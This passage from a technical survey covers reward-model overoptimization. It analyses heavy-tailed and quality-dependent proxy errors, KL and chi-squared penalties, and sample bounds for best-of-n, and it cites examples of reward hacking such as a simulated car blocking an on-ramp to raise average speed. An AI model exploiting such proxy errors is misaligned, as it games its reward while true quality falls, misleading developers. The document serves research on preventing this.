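In the last row, 99.99% of answers come from the original distribution with the top scorers removed, so average quality barely changes. A language model can implement this reweighting of finished answers, because every such reweighting corresponds to a set of token probabilities.

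The penalty fails because KL divergence counts only the logarithm of the density ratio. In the last row the power-law outputs have become 100 billion times likelier. The logarithm of that is 25, and only one answer in 10,000 incurs it. The proxy score, on the other hand, counts at full size. Raising β does not help. Even at β = 1,000 the penalty in that row is about 2.4 points against a gain of at least 10, and a higher t makes it smaller still. The ideal solution for KL-penalized training does not even exist here, because its exponential weights add up to infinity. (A χ² penalty, which grows with the density ratio itself, closes the loophole as long as the scores have finite variance.)

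This proves that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that training need not find them. They think it more likely that proxy score and KL divergence would both keep growing, possibly along with quality. Training also has to sample an output before it can reinforce it, and it is unlikely to sample one with a probability of 10^−15. Best-of-n cannot carry out the construction, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. A reward model with a limited input length has a highest possible score, so "heavy-tailed" can only describe its behaviour over the range that matters in practice.

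"Catastrophic" here also means only that average quality falls back to where it started. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the 2023 post by Thomas and Kwa that led to the paper, objected that this outcome is not very bad. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an earlier skill. As long as errors are independent of quality, selecting for high scores cannot push average quality below its starting level, because a better output is at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

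Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with a KL penalty. Scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, and they diverged from the proxy more clearly at higher powers. The change preserved the ranking of answers, so it wouldn't have affected which ones best-of-n picked. The tail of the scores therefore depends partly on the scale a developer chooses, which affects KL-penalized training but not best-of-n. Compressing the scale has its own risks. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

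### What measurements of the tails have found

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores on the Llama texts, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is far from the theorem's case, where the score can rise with little KL divergence, although the search covered a minute fraction of the possible sequences.

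Newer measurements mostly agree. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tails were close to normal even where the rest of the distribution was not. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, but found heavier tails when they trained a model to attack one of them.

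All of these measure scores, but the theorems about quality depend on errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed errors could produce such scores only if heavy-tailed quality cancelled them almost exactly. To measure the errors themselves, a researcher would need the true quality of the same rare outputs.

Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated a tail index for toxicity scores. The index is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential ones and negative when there is a hard upper limit. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Four models first appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2, because their scores were squeezed between 0 and 1. After rescaling, the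 indices were close to zero or slightly negative. Even an accurate index near zero would not show whether a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed in the sense that the theorem of Kwa and colleagues requires. A density that falls off like exp(−√x) is heavy-tailed in that sense, yet its index is also zero.

A result for one prompt may not carry over to the next. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and the estimates differed widely. In that paper, a "heavy tail" means that many answers score close to the maximum, so the finding is evidence that prompts differ, but not that extreme errors occur.

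### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually raises true quality without limit. If the errors really are light-tailed, this result is hard to reconcile with the overoptimization seen in practice. The researchers attribute the overoptimization to dependence between errors and quality. They also leave open that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the OpenAI models in the 2022 experiment had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

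Dependence is plausible for another reason. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the independence assumption by pointing out that smiles are usually evidence of happy people, but would not be in a world full of smiling replicas. Such a proxy fails in particular regions, and optimization can lead into them.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample that needs only a little dependence between error and quality. Quality is normal with variance 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other answers have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, and the proxy measures the best answers exactly. The table compares this with errors of variance 4 on every answer.

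| Outputs kept | Quality, same errors everywhere | Quality, errors only on middling answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Top 3% | 1.01 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 800 | 1.48 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 2.3 million | 2.29 | 0.57 |

Removing errors from the best and worst answers raises average quality under mild selection, but as selection gets harder, average quality peaks and then falls steeply. Only middling answers still have errors, and very high scores require a large positive error, so hard selection favors middling answers over excellent ones that are scored accurately. The paper gives zero as the limit of average quality under ever harder selection. The correct limit is 1, because the best middling answers, with quality near 1, need the smallest errors to pass. The argument still holds, because average quality would grow without bound if errors had the same distribution at every quality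 level.

For training with a KL penalty, a formula shows exactly where dependence enters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true and a spurious part and finds that misspecification adds one factor to the ideal solution. In the notation used here, the probability of quality v after training is

p(v) ∝ q(v) · exp(v/β) · E[ exp(X/β) | V = v ]

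The first two factors are what a perfect proxy would give. If errors are independent of quality and light-tailed enough for the average to be finite, the last factor is the same for every v and drops out. The trained model then has the same distribution of quality as one trained on a perfect proxy with the same β, and the errors only increase its KL divergence. If errors vary more at some levels of quality, the last factor gives those levels extra weight, which grows as β falls.

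When errors depend on quality and have heavy tails, expected quality can fall without limit as selection gets harder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where this happens even though errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. In their case, the errors have heavier tails where quality is lower. Heavier tails are not always worse, however. In a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed, where low-quality outputs tend to have the largest errors, quality fell faster when the error had a lighter power-law tail.

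### What an observed peak implies

If quality peaks and then falls as optimization increases, the proxy's errors are not independent and normal. They may have heavy tails or depend on quality, but even independent errors with light tails can produce a peak, because the reassuring theorems about light tails apply only in the limit of extreme optimization. Suppose quality is normal with variance 1 and the proxy is exact, except that it adds 5 points to a random 1% of answers. These errors are bounded and independent of quality. Average quality is 1.68 in the top 1 in 13 answers, 0.30 in the top 1 in 118, and 2.37 in the top 1 in 4,400. A developer who stopped measuring at 1 in 118 would see what looks like ordinary overoptimization and miss the later recovery.

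Independent errors cannot push quality below its starting level, at least when the optimizer favours outputs only by their scores. The falsely top-rated answers in the first section's calculation pushed it below that level because all of them were bad. The legal model's drop to 43 points below its starting accuracy could have a similar cause, although training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to proxy errors.

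In reinforcement learning, the effect of an error also depends on how often the model produces the misscored output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a poor but common answer can slow training even if its proxy score is lower than the best answer's. The model keeps producing that answer for a while if it scores above the model's current average.

A developer therefore cannot locate the peak from an estimate of the error variance. In the table of three error types, the same variance was compatible with steady improvement, a plateau and a collapse. The developer needs to know how errors are distributed among the highest-scoring outputs and how they vary with quality there. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that in KL-penalized training, as in the first section's best-of-n example, errors at the top of the ranking cause most of the harm.

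*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from the theorems on Goodhart's law that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. The theorems show that the usual summary statistics are not enough to find this point, but they do not rule out finding it by measurement. The 2022 experiment did so with its gold model, but developers have no such model for the qualities they care about.

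## Setting a KL penalty or budget from an estimate of proxy error

Without a gold model, a developer can usually still estimate the size of the proxy error on the reference model's outputs by having people carefully rate a sample of them. Two inequalities bound the average error after training using only this estimate and a measure of how far training has moved the model.

### The penalized objective

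Training with a KL penalty maximizes

J(p) = (average proxy score under p) − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where p and q are the output distributions of the optimized and reference models, as before. With u for the score, the ideal solution from the first section is

p\*(y) = q(y) · exp( u(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the average of exp(u/β) over the reference model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that p\* is the best choice, rearrange the formula to express the score as u = β · log(p\*/q) + β · log Z, and substitute this into J. The terms in q cancel, which leaves

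J(p) = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero only when p equals p\*. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the model as close as possible to p\*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out. The argument holds only if Z is finite, which it is not for heavy-tailed scores.

### Why a fixed penalty is not a fixed budget

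Suppose the reference model's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Multiplying that bell curve by exp(u/β) moves it up by s²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared shift divided by 2s², so

gain in proxy score = s²/β  and  KL = s²/(2β²)

With β = 0.5, training reaches a KL divergence of 2 nats if the spread of the reward model's scores, s, is 1, and 8 nats if s is 2. Doubling every score therefore quadruples the KL divergence if β stays the same. To reach a chosen KL budget K, the developer needs to measure s first, then set β = s/√(2K).

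A fixed β also leads to stronger optimization against noisier proxies. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the proxy is perfect, then s = 1 and β = 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 2 nats. Adding independent normal errors with a variance of 3 raises s to 2 and the KL divergence to 8 nats, but true quality improves by 2 points in both cases. The other 6 nats only raise the error. The extra optimization doesn't reduce average quality when errors are normal and independent, but with other kinds of error it could push the model past the point where true quality peaks.

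A controller like the one in the first section holds the distance to a target instead. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a generative model to design power-converter circuits, uses the rule

new β = old β · exp( α · (KL − target) )

where α sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and a target of 8 nats, a model at 12 nats has its β raised by 49% at the next update. *PowerGenie* also keeps β between a minimum and a maximum, so that one bad estimate of the KL divergence can't send it to an extreme.

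Constrained optimization gives a similar rule for adjusting β. The developer maximizes the proxy score subject to KL ≤ K and treats β as the multiplier on that constraint, raising it while the model is over the limit and lowering it while the model is under. Here β can fall to zero and the model can stay inside the limit, whereas a controller with a positive minimum β keeps steering toward its target. When the limit binds, β equals the extra proxy score from allowing one more nat of KL.

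Both methods usually control the average KL across prompts, so the KL on each prompt can differ. If half the prompts have s = 1 and half have s = 2, an average target of 5 nats gives β = 0.5, with a KL of 2 nats on the first half and 8 on the second. Prompts with a wider spread of scores get more optimization pressure, whether the spread comes from real differences in quality or from noise.

### A bound for errors with light tails

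The formula for J(p) also gives the first of the two inequalities. KL(p ‖ p\*) is never negative, so J(p) can't exceed β · log Z. This remains true if any other quantity replaces the score and any positive number t replaces β. Putting in the proxy error X, and writing K for KL(p ‖ q), gives

average error under p ≤ t · K + t · log( average of exp(X/t) under q )

Now suppose that the errors average zero on the reference model's outputs and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation e. (This is a stricter condition than being light-tailed, which also allows exponential tails.) The last term is then at most e²/(2t). The sum t·K + e²/(2t) is smallest at t = e/√(2K), where it gives

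average error under p ≤ e · √(2K)

With e = 0.5, training can raise the average error by at most 1 point at 2 nats and 2 points at 8 nats. For errors with exponential tails, a similar bound has an extra term proportional to K.

For normal scores, the gain in proxy score can also be written as s·√(2K). Subtracting the largest possible error leaves

gain in true quality ≥ (s − e) · √(2K)

The gain and the error bound both grow with the square root of the KL divergence K, so this inequality can show whether the proxy is accurate enough to guarantee improvement, but not when to stop optimizing. The guaranteed improvement keeps growing with K if s is larger than e, but there is no guarantee at any K if e is larger. That can happen when errors tend to be high where quality is low, as in the earlier example where selection did harm from the second sample on. The guarantee is also conservative. If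 quality and error are independent and each has a variance of 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.41·√(2K), while the actual gain is 0.71·√(2K).

A stopping point does appear if the proxy score stops rising so steadily, as it must when scores have a maximum. One more nat adds β to the proxy score and e/√(2K) to the possible error. The guarantee is therefore largest where

β = e / √(2K)

With e = 0.5 and a model at a KL divergence of 8 nats, this gives β = 0.125. Lowering β further would increase the possible error more than the proxy score.

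### A bound that needs only the mean squared error

A developer who can't vouch for the tails may still know the mean squared error. The average error under p equals the average under q of the density ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gives

average error under p ≤ √( mean density ratio × mean squared error )

where the mean density ratio is taken over the optimized model's outputs and the mean squared error over the reference model's. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is this mean density ratio minus one:

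χ²(p ‖ q) = (average of p(y)/q(y) under p) − 1

Chi-squared divergence is zero when the two models are identical. It averages the density ratio, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared divergence is far more sensitive to outputs that training has made thousands of times more likely.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the mean squared error is 0.01, a root-mean-square error of 0.1. The proxy could be exactly right on 99% of outputs and off by a full point on the other 1%. If selection keeps only 1% of outputs, they could all be ones the proxy scores wrongly. The density ratio is then 100, and the bound gives √(100 × 0.01) = 1, the largest error possible. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the errors.

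The same KL divergence can correspond to very different values of χ². At 10 nats, keeping only a fixed set of outputs multiplies the typical error by at most 148, while exponentially reweighting normally distributed scores multiplies it by up to exp(K), or about 22,000. A KL budget alone therefore can't enforce this second bound, and a developer who wants the guarantee has to limit χ² directly.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use this bound to analyse how a learned reward goes wrong as the language model changes. They split the density ratio into one factor for the change in the language model and another for any difference between the reward model's training prompts and the prompts in use. Prompts can be unfamiliar to the reward model even if the language model has hardly changed, and no KL penalty would help with that.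 They also acknowledge that developers usually can't observe the mean squared error, because preference labels show only which of two answers is better.

Tang and colleagues also analyze clipping. When developers estimate the KL divergence, they often cap extreme log density ratios to keep training stable. A low cap reduces noise but distorts the objective, and collecting more data does not remove the distortion. The paper derives a compromise in which the share of clipped outputs depends on the number of prompts and answers. With four answers per prompt and 95% confidence, the formula clips roughly the most extreme 14% of outputs for 1,000 prompts and about 4% for 10,000. This does not protect against proxy error, because once an output is past the cap, making it more likely does not increase the penalty, even though its contribution to χ² keeps growing. The analysis gives no corresponding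 rule for β, and the main text reports no training runs.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned the χ² bound into a training method and tested it. They measure reliability by the correlation r between proxy score and true quality under the reference model. If σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score there, they prove that

gain in true quality ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy score / σ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

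with the gain in true quality measured in its own standard deviations. Maximizing the right-hand side is the same as maximizing the proxy score minus λ·√χ², with

λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

This rule sets the penalty from the proxy's reliability. The coefficient is 0.87σ at r = 0.5, 0.44σ at r = 0.9, and zero for a perfect proxy. If training makes the bracketed expression positive, true quality must have improved. A developer who knows r can check whether it is positive without measuring true quality on the new outputs.

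The researchers trained models in five settings, with five random seeds for each kind and strength of penalty. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commute time. Without a penalty, a controlled car learned to stop on the on-ramp and block everyone behind it so that highway traffic could flow. The other simulations involved pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a robot watering tomatoes. In the language-model setting, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The table shows the median true reward for each method at its best coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

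| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Best χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the simulations, much of the advantage of the best χ² penalties came from comparing the situations that the two models reached. An ordinary KL penalty compares the actions the models choose in the same situation. Slightly lower insulin doses look harmless one at a time, but they can add up to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on the situations reached also did far better on insulin (−48.9) than an ordinary one, and it beat χ² on the pandemic task (−10.24). The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer to a prompt, but Laidlaw and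 colleagues expected them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

The language-model result is therefore the cleanest comparison of χ² and KL. The gap in median reward was small, but the χ² penalty was much easier to set. Models trained with it beat the reference model at every tested coefficient from 0.0008 to 0.08, while those trained with the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o-mini, the five χ² runs had win rates between 52% and 54% against the reference model. The KL runs had a similar median of 51.5%, but one collapsed to 12%.

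These experiments did not test whether the formula gives the right coefficient. The researchers tried a range of values and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a developer could not do in practice. In all four simulations, the best coefficient for the most successful χ² method was 0.2σ. The formula gives this value for a correlation of 0.98, so if the actual correlations were lower, the best penalty was weaker than the guarantee requires.

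Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the exact worst case. Measure proxy score and true quality in standard deviations from their averages. True quality is then r times the proxy score plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score on the reference model's outputs. Training can raise the proxy score by g and still, at worst, push the remainder down:

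gain in true quality ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² )

The penalty's strength relative to the proxy score is now √(1 − r²)/r, which grows without limit as the correlation r approaches zero. At r = 0.4 it is 2.3, compared with 0.92 under the earlier formula.

We can use this inequality to set a KL budget. For normal scores under an ordinary KL penalty, g = √(2K) and χ² = exp(2K) − 1. The table shows where the guaranteed gain is highest and where it falls to zero.

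| Correlation r | KL budget with the best guarantee (nats) | Matching β | Guaranteed gain in quality | Guarantee disappears at (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 3.3s | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 1.6s | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 1.0s | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 0.6s | 1.16 | 2.8 |

A correlation of 0.9 guarantees improvement only up to 1.4 nats, and the guaranteed improvement is largest at about half a nat. These budgets are far smaller than the roughly 200 nats that Wolf and colleagues' first round could reach before the gold score collapsed. In the worst case, true quality follows the score over the ordinary range and then drops sharply at the highest scores. If quality and score are in fact jointly normal, quality never declines and even the largest budget in the table is needlessly strict. The two cases can't be told apart from the correlation alone, so a guarantee based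 only on it has to allow for the drop.

Liu and colleagues trained directly on their worst-case formula in the same five settings. Their method had better worst-case returns than the original χ² method, partly because it optimizes that quantity, and its true rewards were competitive. They also found that the χ² method had sometimes visited situations the reference policy never reached, because the network that estimated density ratios was undertrained. This is much less of a problem with language models, because developers can compute the probability of an answer directly.

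### What large training runs do now

Most current recipes drop the KL term by setting β = 0, according to *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, calls this common practice and reports that it allows larger changes to the model without causing overoptimization or instability. The model's training relies on verifiable rewards, so the finding may not carry over to a learned reward model.

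Like Lambert, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ties dropping the KL penalty to the use of verifiable rewards, since the penalty comes from work with learned reward models. Dropping it also saves the memory and compute needed to run the reference model alongside the model being trained.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that two well-known reasoning recipes, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, omit the KL penalty but still clip their updates. Clipping limits the incentive to change a token's probability far in one update, but it does not cap the total distance the policy moves over thousands of updates. It is still an open question whether clipping alone can keep enough probability on good answers. The same paper notes that a penalty toward a fixed reference is still common with learned reward models.

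*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept a KL term in a training stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks and general requests, but reports that different domains benefited from different strengths. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better. This fits the idea of allowing more optimization where the signal is more reliable, although the paper presents it as an empirical finding and gives no values for β in its description of the algorithm. A KL term can also have an unrelated purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) minimizes KL divergence to more than ten specialist models to merge their skills into one model, which pulls that model toward new teachers rather than limiting its distance from the starting point.

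Arguments for keeping a KL penalty often concern stability and retained skills rather than proxy error. *APO* (2025), which studied models that handle images and text, found that reasoning improved faster without the penalty but that training with it preserved more general ability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept a penalty during unusually long training because it maintained the variety of the model's answers and made training more stable. The paper argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models that have had no earlier fine-tuning. As training progressed, the penalty began to dominate and learning slowed, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. Each replacement restarts the KL measurement from zero, so the penalty limits the distance from the latest reference but not from the original model, on whose outputs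 a developer would have measured the proxy error.

A KL penalty may make little difference for small models on checkable mathematics. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) compared runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it.

Published KL coefficients are hard to compare without knowing the spread of the scores. The Rufus-Air recipe uses 0.001, while the best coefficient in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment was 0.025. The effect of a coefficient can also change abruptly. Under the ideal solution, two answers with equal scores keep the relative odds that the reference model gave them. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained networks followed this closely when the KL coefficient, β, was 0.04 or higher. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, the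 behaviour switched somewhere between 0.02 and 0.003.

A published β may not produce the penalty that the formula describes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines the ways training programs estimate the KL term. The simplest estimate is the log density ratio of each sampled output. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct penalty on average, but adding it directly to the training loss contributes only noise, because the program then differentiates only the output's log-probability, and that derivative averages zero over the model's own samples. The estimate commonly used with GRPO gives the right average KL divergence but a biased gradient. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* team corrected this by reweighting each sample, because the original version could make very large updates to tokens that had become unlikely and destabilize training. Measuring a run's KL divergence is safer than inferring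 it from β, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers watch it closely, partly because a very large value can reveal a bug.

None of these training recipes sets β from a measured error or correlation. *APO* adjusts β automatically, but according to the difficulty of the question. Liu and colleagues' method does take the correlation as an input, but they chose its value by trying several and keeping the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.4 for the language model and 0.9 for insulin. They write that there is currently no principled way to select this value.

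Carefully rating 300 outputs from the reference model would give a standard error of about 0.03 for the correlation at r = 0.7. The main obstacle is that the resulting guarantee would allow so little optimization that few developers would accept it. Justifying a larger budget requires evidence about the highest-scoring outputs. Developers can sweep β without relying on this strict guarantee, but they still need a trustworthy measure of true quality to choose among the finished models.

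## How many samples a given reward-model error allows

Best-of-n is easier to bound than training because the number of samples limits how much more likely any output can become. Best-of-n can return an output y only if the reference model produces it in at least one of the n draws. If a single draw produces y with probability q(y), the chance that at least one of n draws does is at most n·q(y), so the density ratio between best-of-n and the reference model is at most n. With n = 100, an answer that the reference model gives once in 100,000 attempts reaches the user at most once in 1,000, however highly the reward model rates it.

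Two papers turn this limit into a formula for n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) judges best-of-n by average quality, while *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges it by win rate. Both define *regret* as how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison model, such as one that gives only correct answers. Both take the reward model's accuracy on the reference model's ordinary outputs as given.

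### A formula for average quality

Put scores and true quality on the same scale from 0 to 1, and let e be the root-mean-square proxy error on the reference model's outputs to one prompt. The previous section's Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits the average error after selection to e times the square root of the mean density ratio. For best-of-n that ratio is at most n, so

average error of the returned answer ≤ e·√n

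The benefit of more samples depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure with a coefficient C. C is the average ratio of the comparison model's density to the reference model's, taken over the comparison model's outputs. If 20% of the reference model's answers are good and the comparison model gives only those, in the same proportions, C is 5. A larger C means good answers are rarer among the reference model's outputs.

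To see how fast n samples catch up with the comparison model, imagine imitating it by going through the samples and accepting each with a probability proportional to its density ratio, capped at some level M. The cap loses at most a share C/M of the comparison model's outputs, and the chance of accepting none of the samples is about exp(−n/M). Setting M a little below n, by a logarithmic factor, makes the two losses add up to roughly C/n. Best-of-n chooses the highest-scoring answer from the same samples, so its score is at least as high as the imitation's. Without constants and logarithms, this gives

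regret ≲ C/n + e·√n

The slope is zero where C/n² = e/(2√n), so the best number of samples is

n = (2C/e)^(2/3)

and the regret there is proportional to (C·e²)^(1/3). With C = 5:

| Root-mean-square error (e) | Best n | Regret at that n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 464 | 0.03 |

A tenfold smaller error allows about 4.6 times as many samples.

Huang and colleagues also proved that the e·√n term is unavoidable for best-of-n. In a simple version of their construction, a trap answer makes up 1/(2n) of the reference model's outputs. The reward model gives it the top score of 1, but its quality is only 1 − e·√n. Because the trap is so rare, it adds just e²/2 to the mean squared error. But about 39% of the time, at least one of the n samples is the trap, and best-of-n returns it. With n = 100 and e = 0.05, the trap makes up 0.5% of outputs, its quality is half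 a point below its score, and it lowers the quality of the selected answer by about 0.2 points on average. The construction sets the trap's frequency to suit n. At n = 10, best-of-n would return the same trap only 5% of the time, and a developer can't tell from e alone which case applies.

On some problems, best-of-n has a regret of about e^(2/3), up to logarithms, even with the ideal n. The corresponding lower limit for any method is proportional to e·√C, which shrinks faster as the reward model improves. Best-of-n does worse because raising n finds better answers, but lowering n is the only protection against reward-model errors. A more elaborate algorithm in the same paper handles the two separately and reaches the better rate.

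### When every good answer is within easy reach

Best-of-n does much better if the comparison model makes no output more than C∞ times as likely as the reference model does, for some modest C∞. This condition is called *uniform coverage*. The imitation then needs no cap above C∞, so it loses nothing to capping and fails only if it accepts none of the samples:

regret ≲ exp(−n/C∞) + e·√n

The first term now shrinks exponentially, and the recommended n is about C∞·log(1/e). Reducing the error tenfold adds about 2.3·C∞ samples instead of multiplying n.

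Tasks with right and wrong answers fit this case. If the comparison model gives only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, every right answer has the same density ratio, so C and C∞ are equal. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a similar count. If each sample is good with probability γ, then (1/γ)·log(1/δ) samples include a good one with probability at least 1 − δ. When γ is 20%, about 23 samples are enough for a 99% chance of a good one.

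The opening worked example, where 20% of outputs were good and a fraction f were bad but rated above everything else, behaves the same way. Counting each false top rating as an error of a full point makes e equal to √f:

| Falsely top-rated outputs (f) | Error (e) | n from 5·log(1/e) | Actual best n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 6 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 17 | 24 |

The formula is close, but it becomes too cautious as the reward model improves, because e·√n overstates the harm from rare, all-or-nothing errors. The n-fold limit alone caps the chance of returning a falsely top-rated answer at n·f. At f = 0.01 and n = 14, that cap is 0.14, while e·√n is 0.37.

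Uniform coverage is a demanding assumption for open-ended writing, where the comparison model may strongly favour a few answers that the reference model hardly ever gives. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which each successive answer is four times rarer under the reference model but only twice as rare under the comparison model. If this pattern continues for 20 answers before the density ratio levels off, C is about 8 while C∞ is about a million, so a rule based on C∞ would require millions of samples.

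That would be a large overestimate, since the comparison model rarely gives the answers with extreme ratios. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) instead measures coverage as the share of the comparison model's outputs whose density ratio is M or more. With accurate scores, 2M·log(1/δ) samples are enough to come within that share plus δ of the comparison model's average quality. In the example, only 0.4% of the comparison model's outputs have a ratio of 100 or more, so with δ = 0.01, about 920 samples bring the regret below 0.014.

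### A formula for win rate

Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error by its misranking rate m. This is the share of output pairs, drawn from the reference model, on which the reward model and true quality disagree about which output is better. A pair counts as half a disagreement if its outputs tie on reward or on true quality, but not both. The paper measures success by the win rate against the reference model, counting ties as half a win.

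If best-of-n supplies the first output in each pair, then by the n-fold limit each possible pair becomes at most n times as likely, so the reward model misranks at most a fraction n·m of the pairs. The win rate according to the reward model can therefore exceed the true win rate by at most n·m.

According to the reward model's own ranking, the highest of n draws beats a fresh draw with probability n/(n+1). Subtracting the possible error gives a guarantee with no unknown constants:

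true win rate ≥ n/(n+1) − n·m

The right-hand side is largest near n = 1/√m − 1. This gives 9 samples and a guaranteed win rate of 81% for m = 1%, about 31 samples and 94% for m = 0.1%, and 99 samples and 98% for m = 0.01%.

Sriraman and Block's theorem allows any comparison model. As before, the regret includes the share of the comparison model's outputs lost to a cap near n, which is at most about C/n. The only change is in the cost of errors:

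regret ≲ C/n + n·m

This is smallest at n = √(C/m), so a tenfold smaller misranking rate allows about 3.2 times as many samples. If the comparisons are against another model that makes outputs up to L times as likely as the reference model does, the error term grows by a factor of L.

With n tuned in this way, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The lower bound is proved by considering outputs that the selection method doesn't favour, since any method must leave some. Suppose a set of these, with total probability m under the reference model, is better than its scores indicate. This changes few pairwise rankings, and the method can't detect it from the scores, but a comparison model that favours the set will win more often. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for preference models, which compare two answers directly instead of scoring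 each one. Its methods have a worst-case shortfall proportional to the preference model's error times uniform coverage, with a matching lower bound.

The factors of 4.6 and 3.2 can't be compared directly, because e and m are different kinds of error, and the same improvement to a reward model can reduce them by different factors. Suppose the reward model misjudges a fraction f of outputs by a full point, and a developer cuts f tenfold. The root-mean-square error e is √f, so it falls by a factor of only 3.2, and the average-quality formula allows 2.2 times as many samples. The misranking rate m falls roughly tenfold, so the win-rate formula allows 3.2 times as many.

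### Average quality or win rate

The two papers give different advice, although their mathematical results do not contradict each other. Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n can be substantially worse than the best available method, while Sriraman and Block attribute that weakness to the assumptions behind the result. The underlying disagreement is about how much a rare, very bad answer should count.

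Suppose the quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks these answers perfectly. One answer in 1,000 is dangerous, with a quality of −50, but the reward model rates it above all the ordinary ones.

| Samples (n) | Average quality | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 90% |
| 31 | −0.59 | 94% |
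| 100 | −3.86 | 90% |

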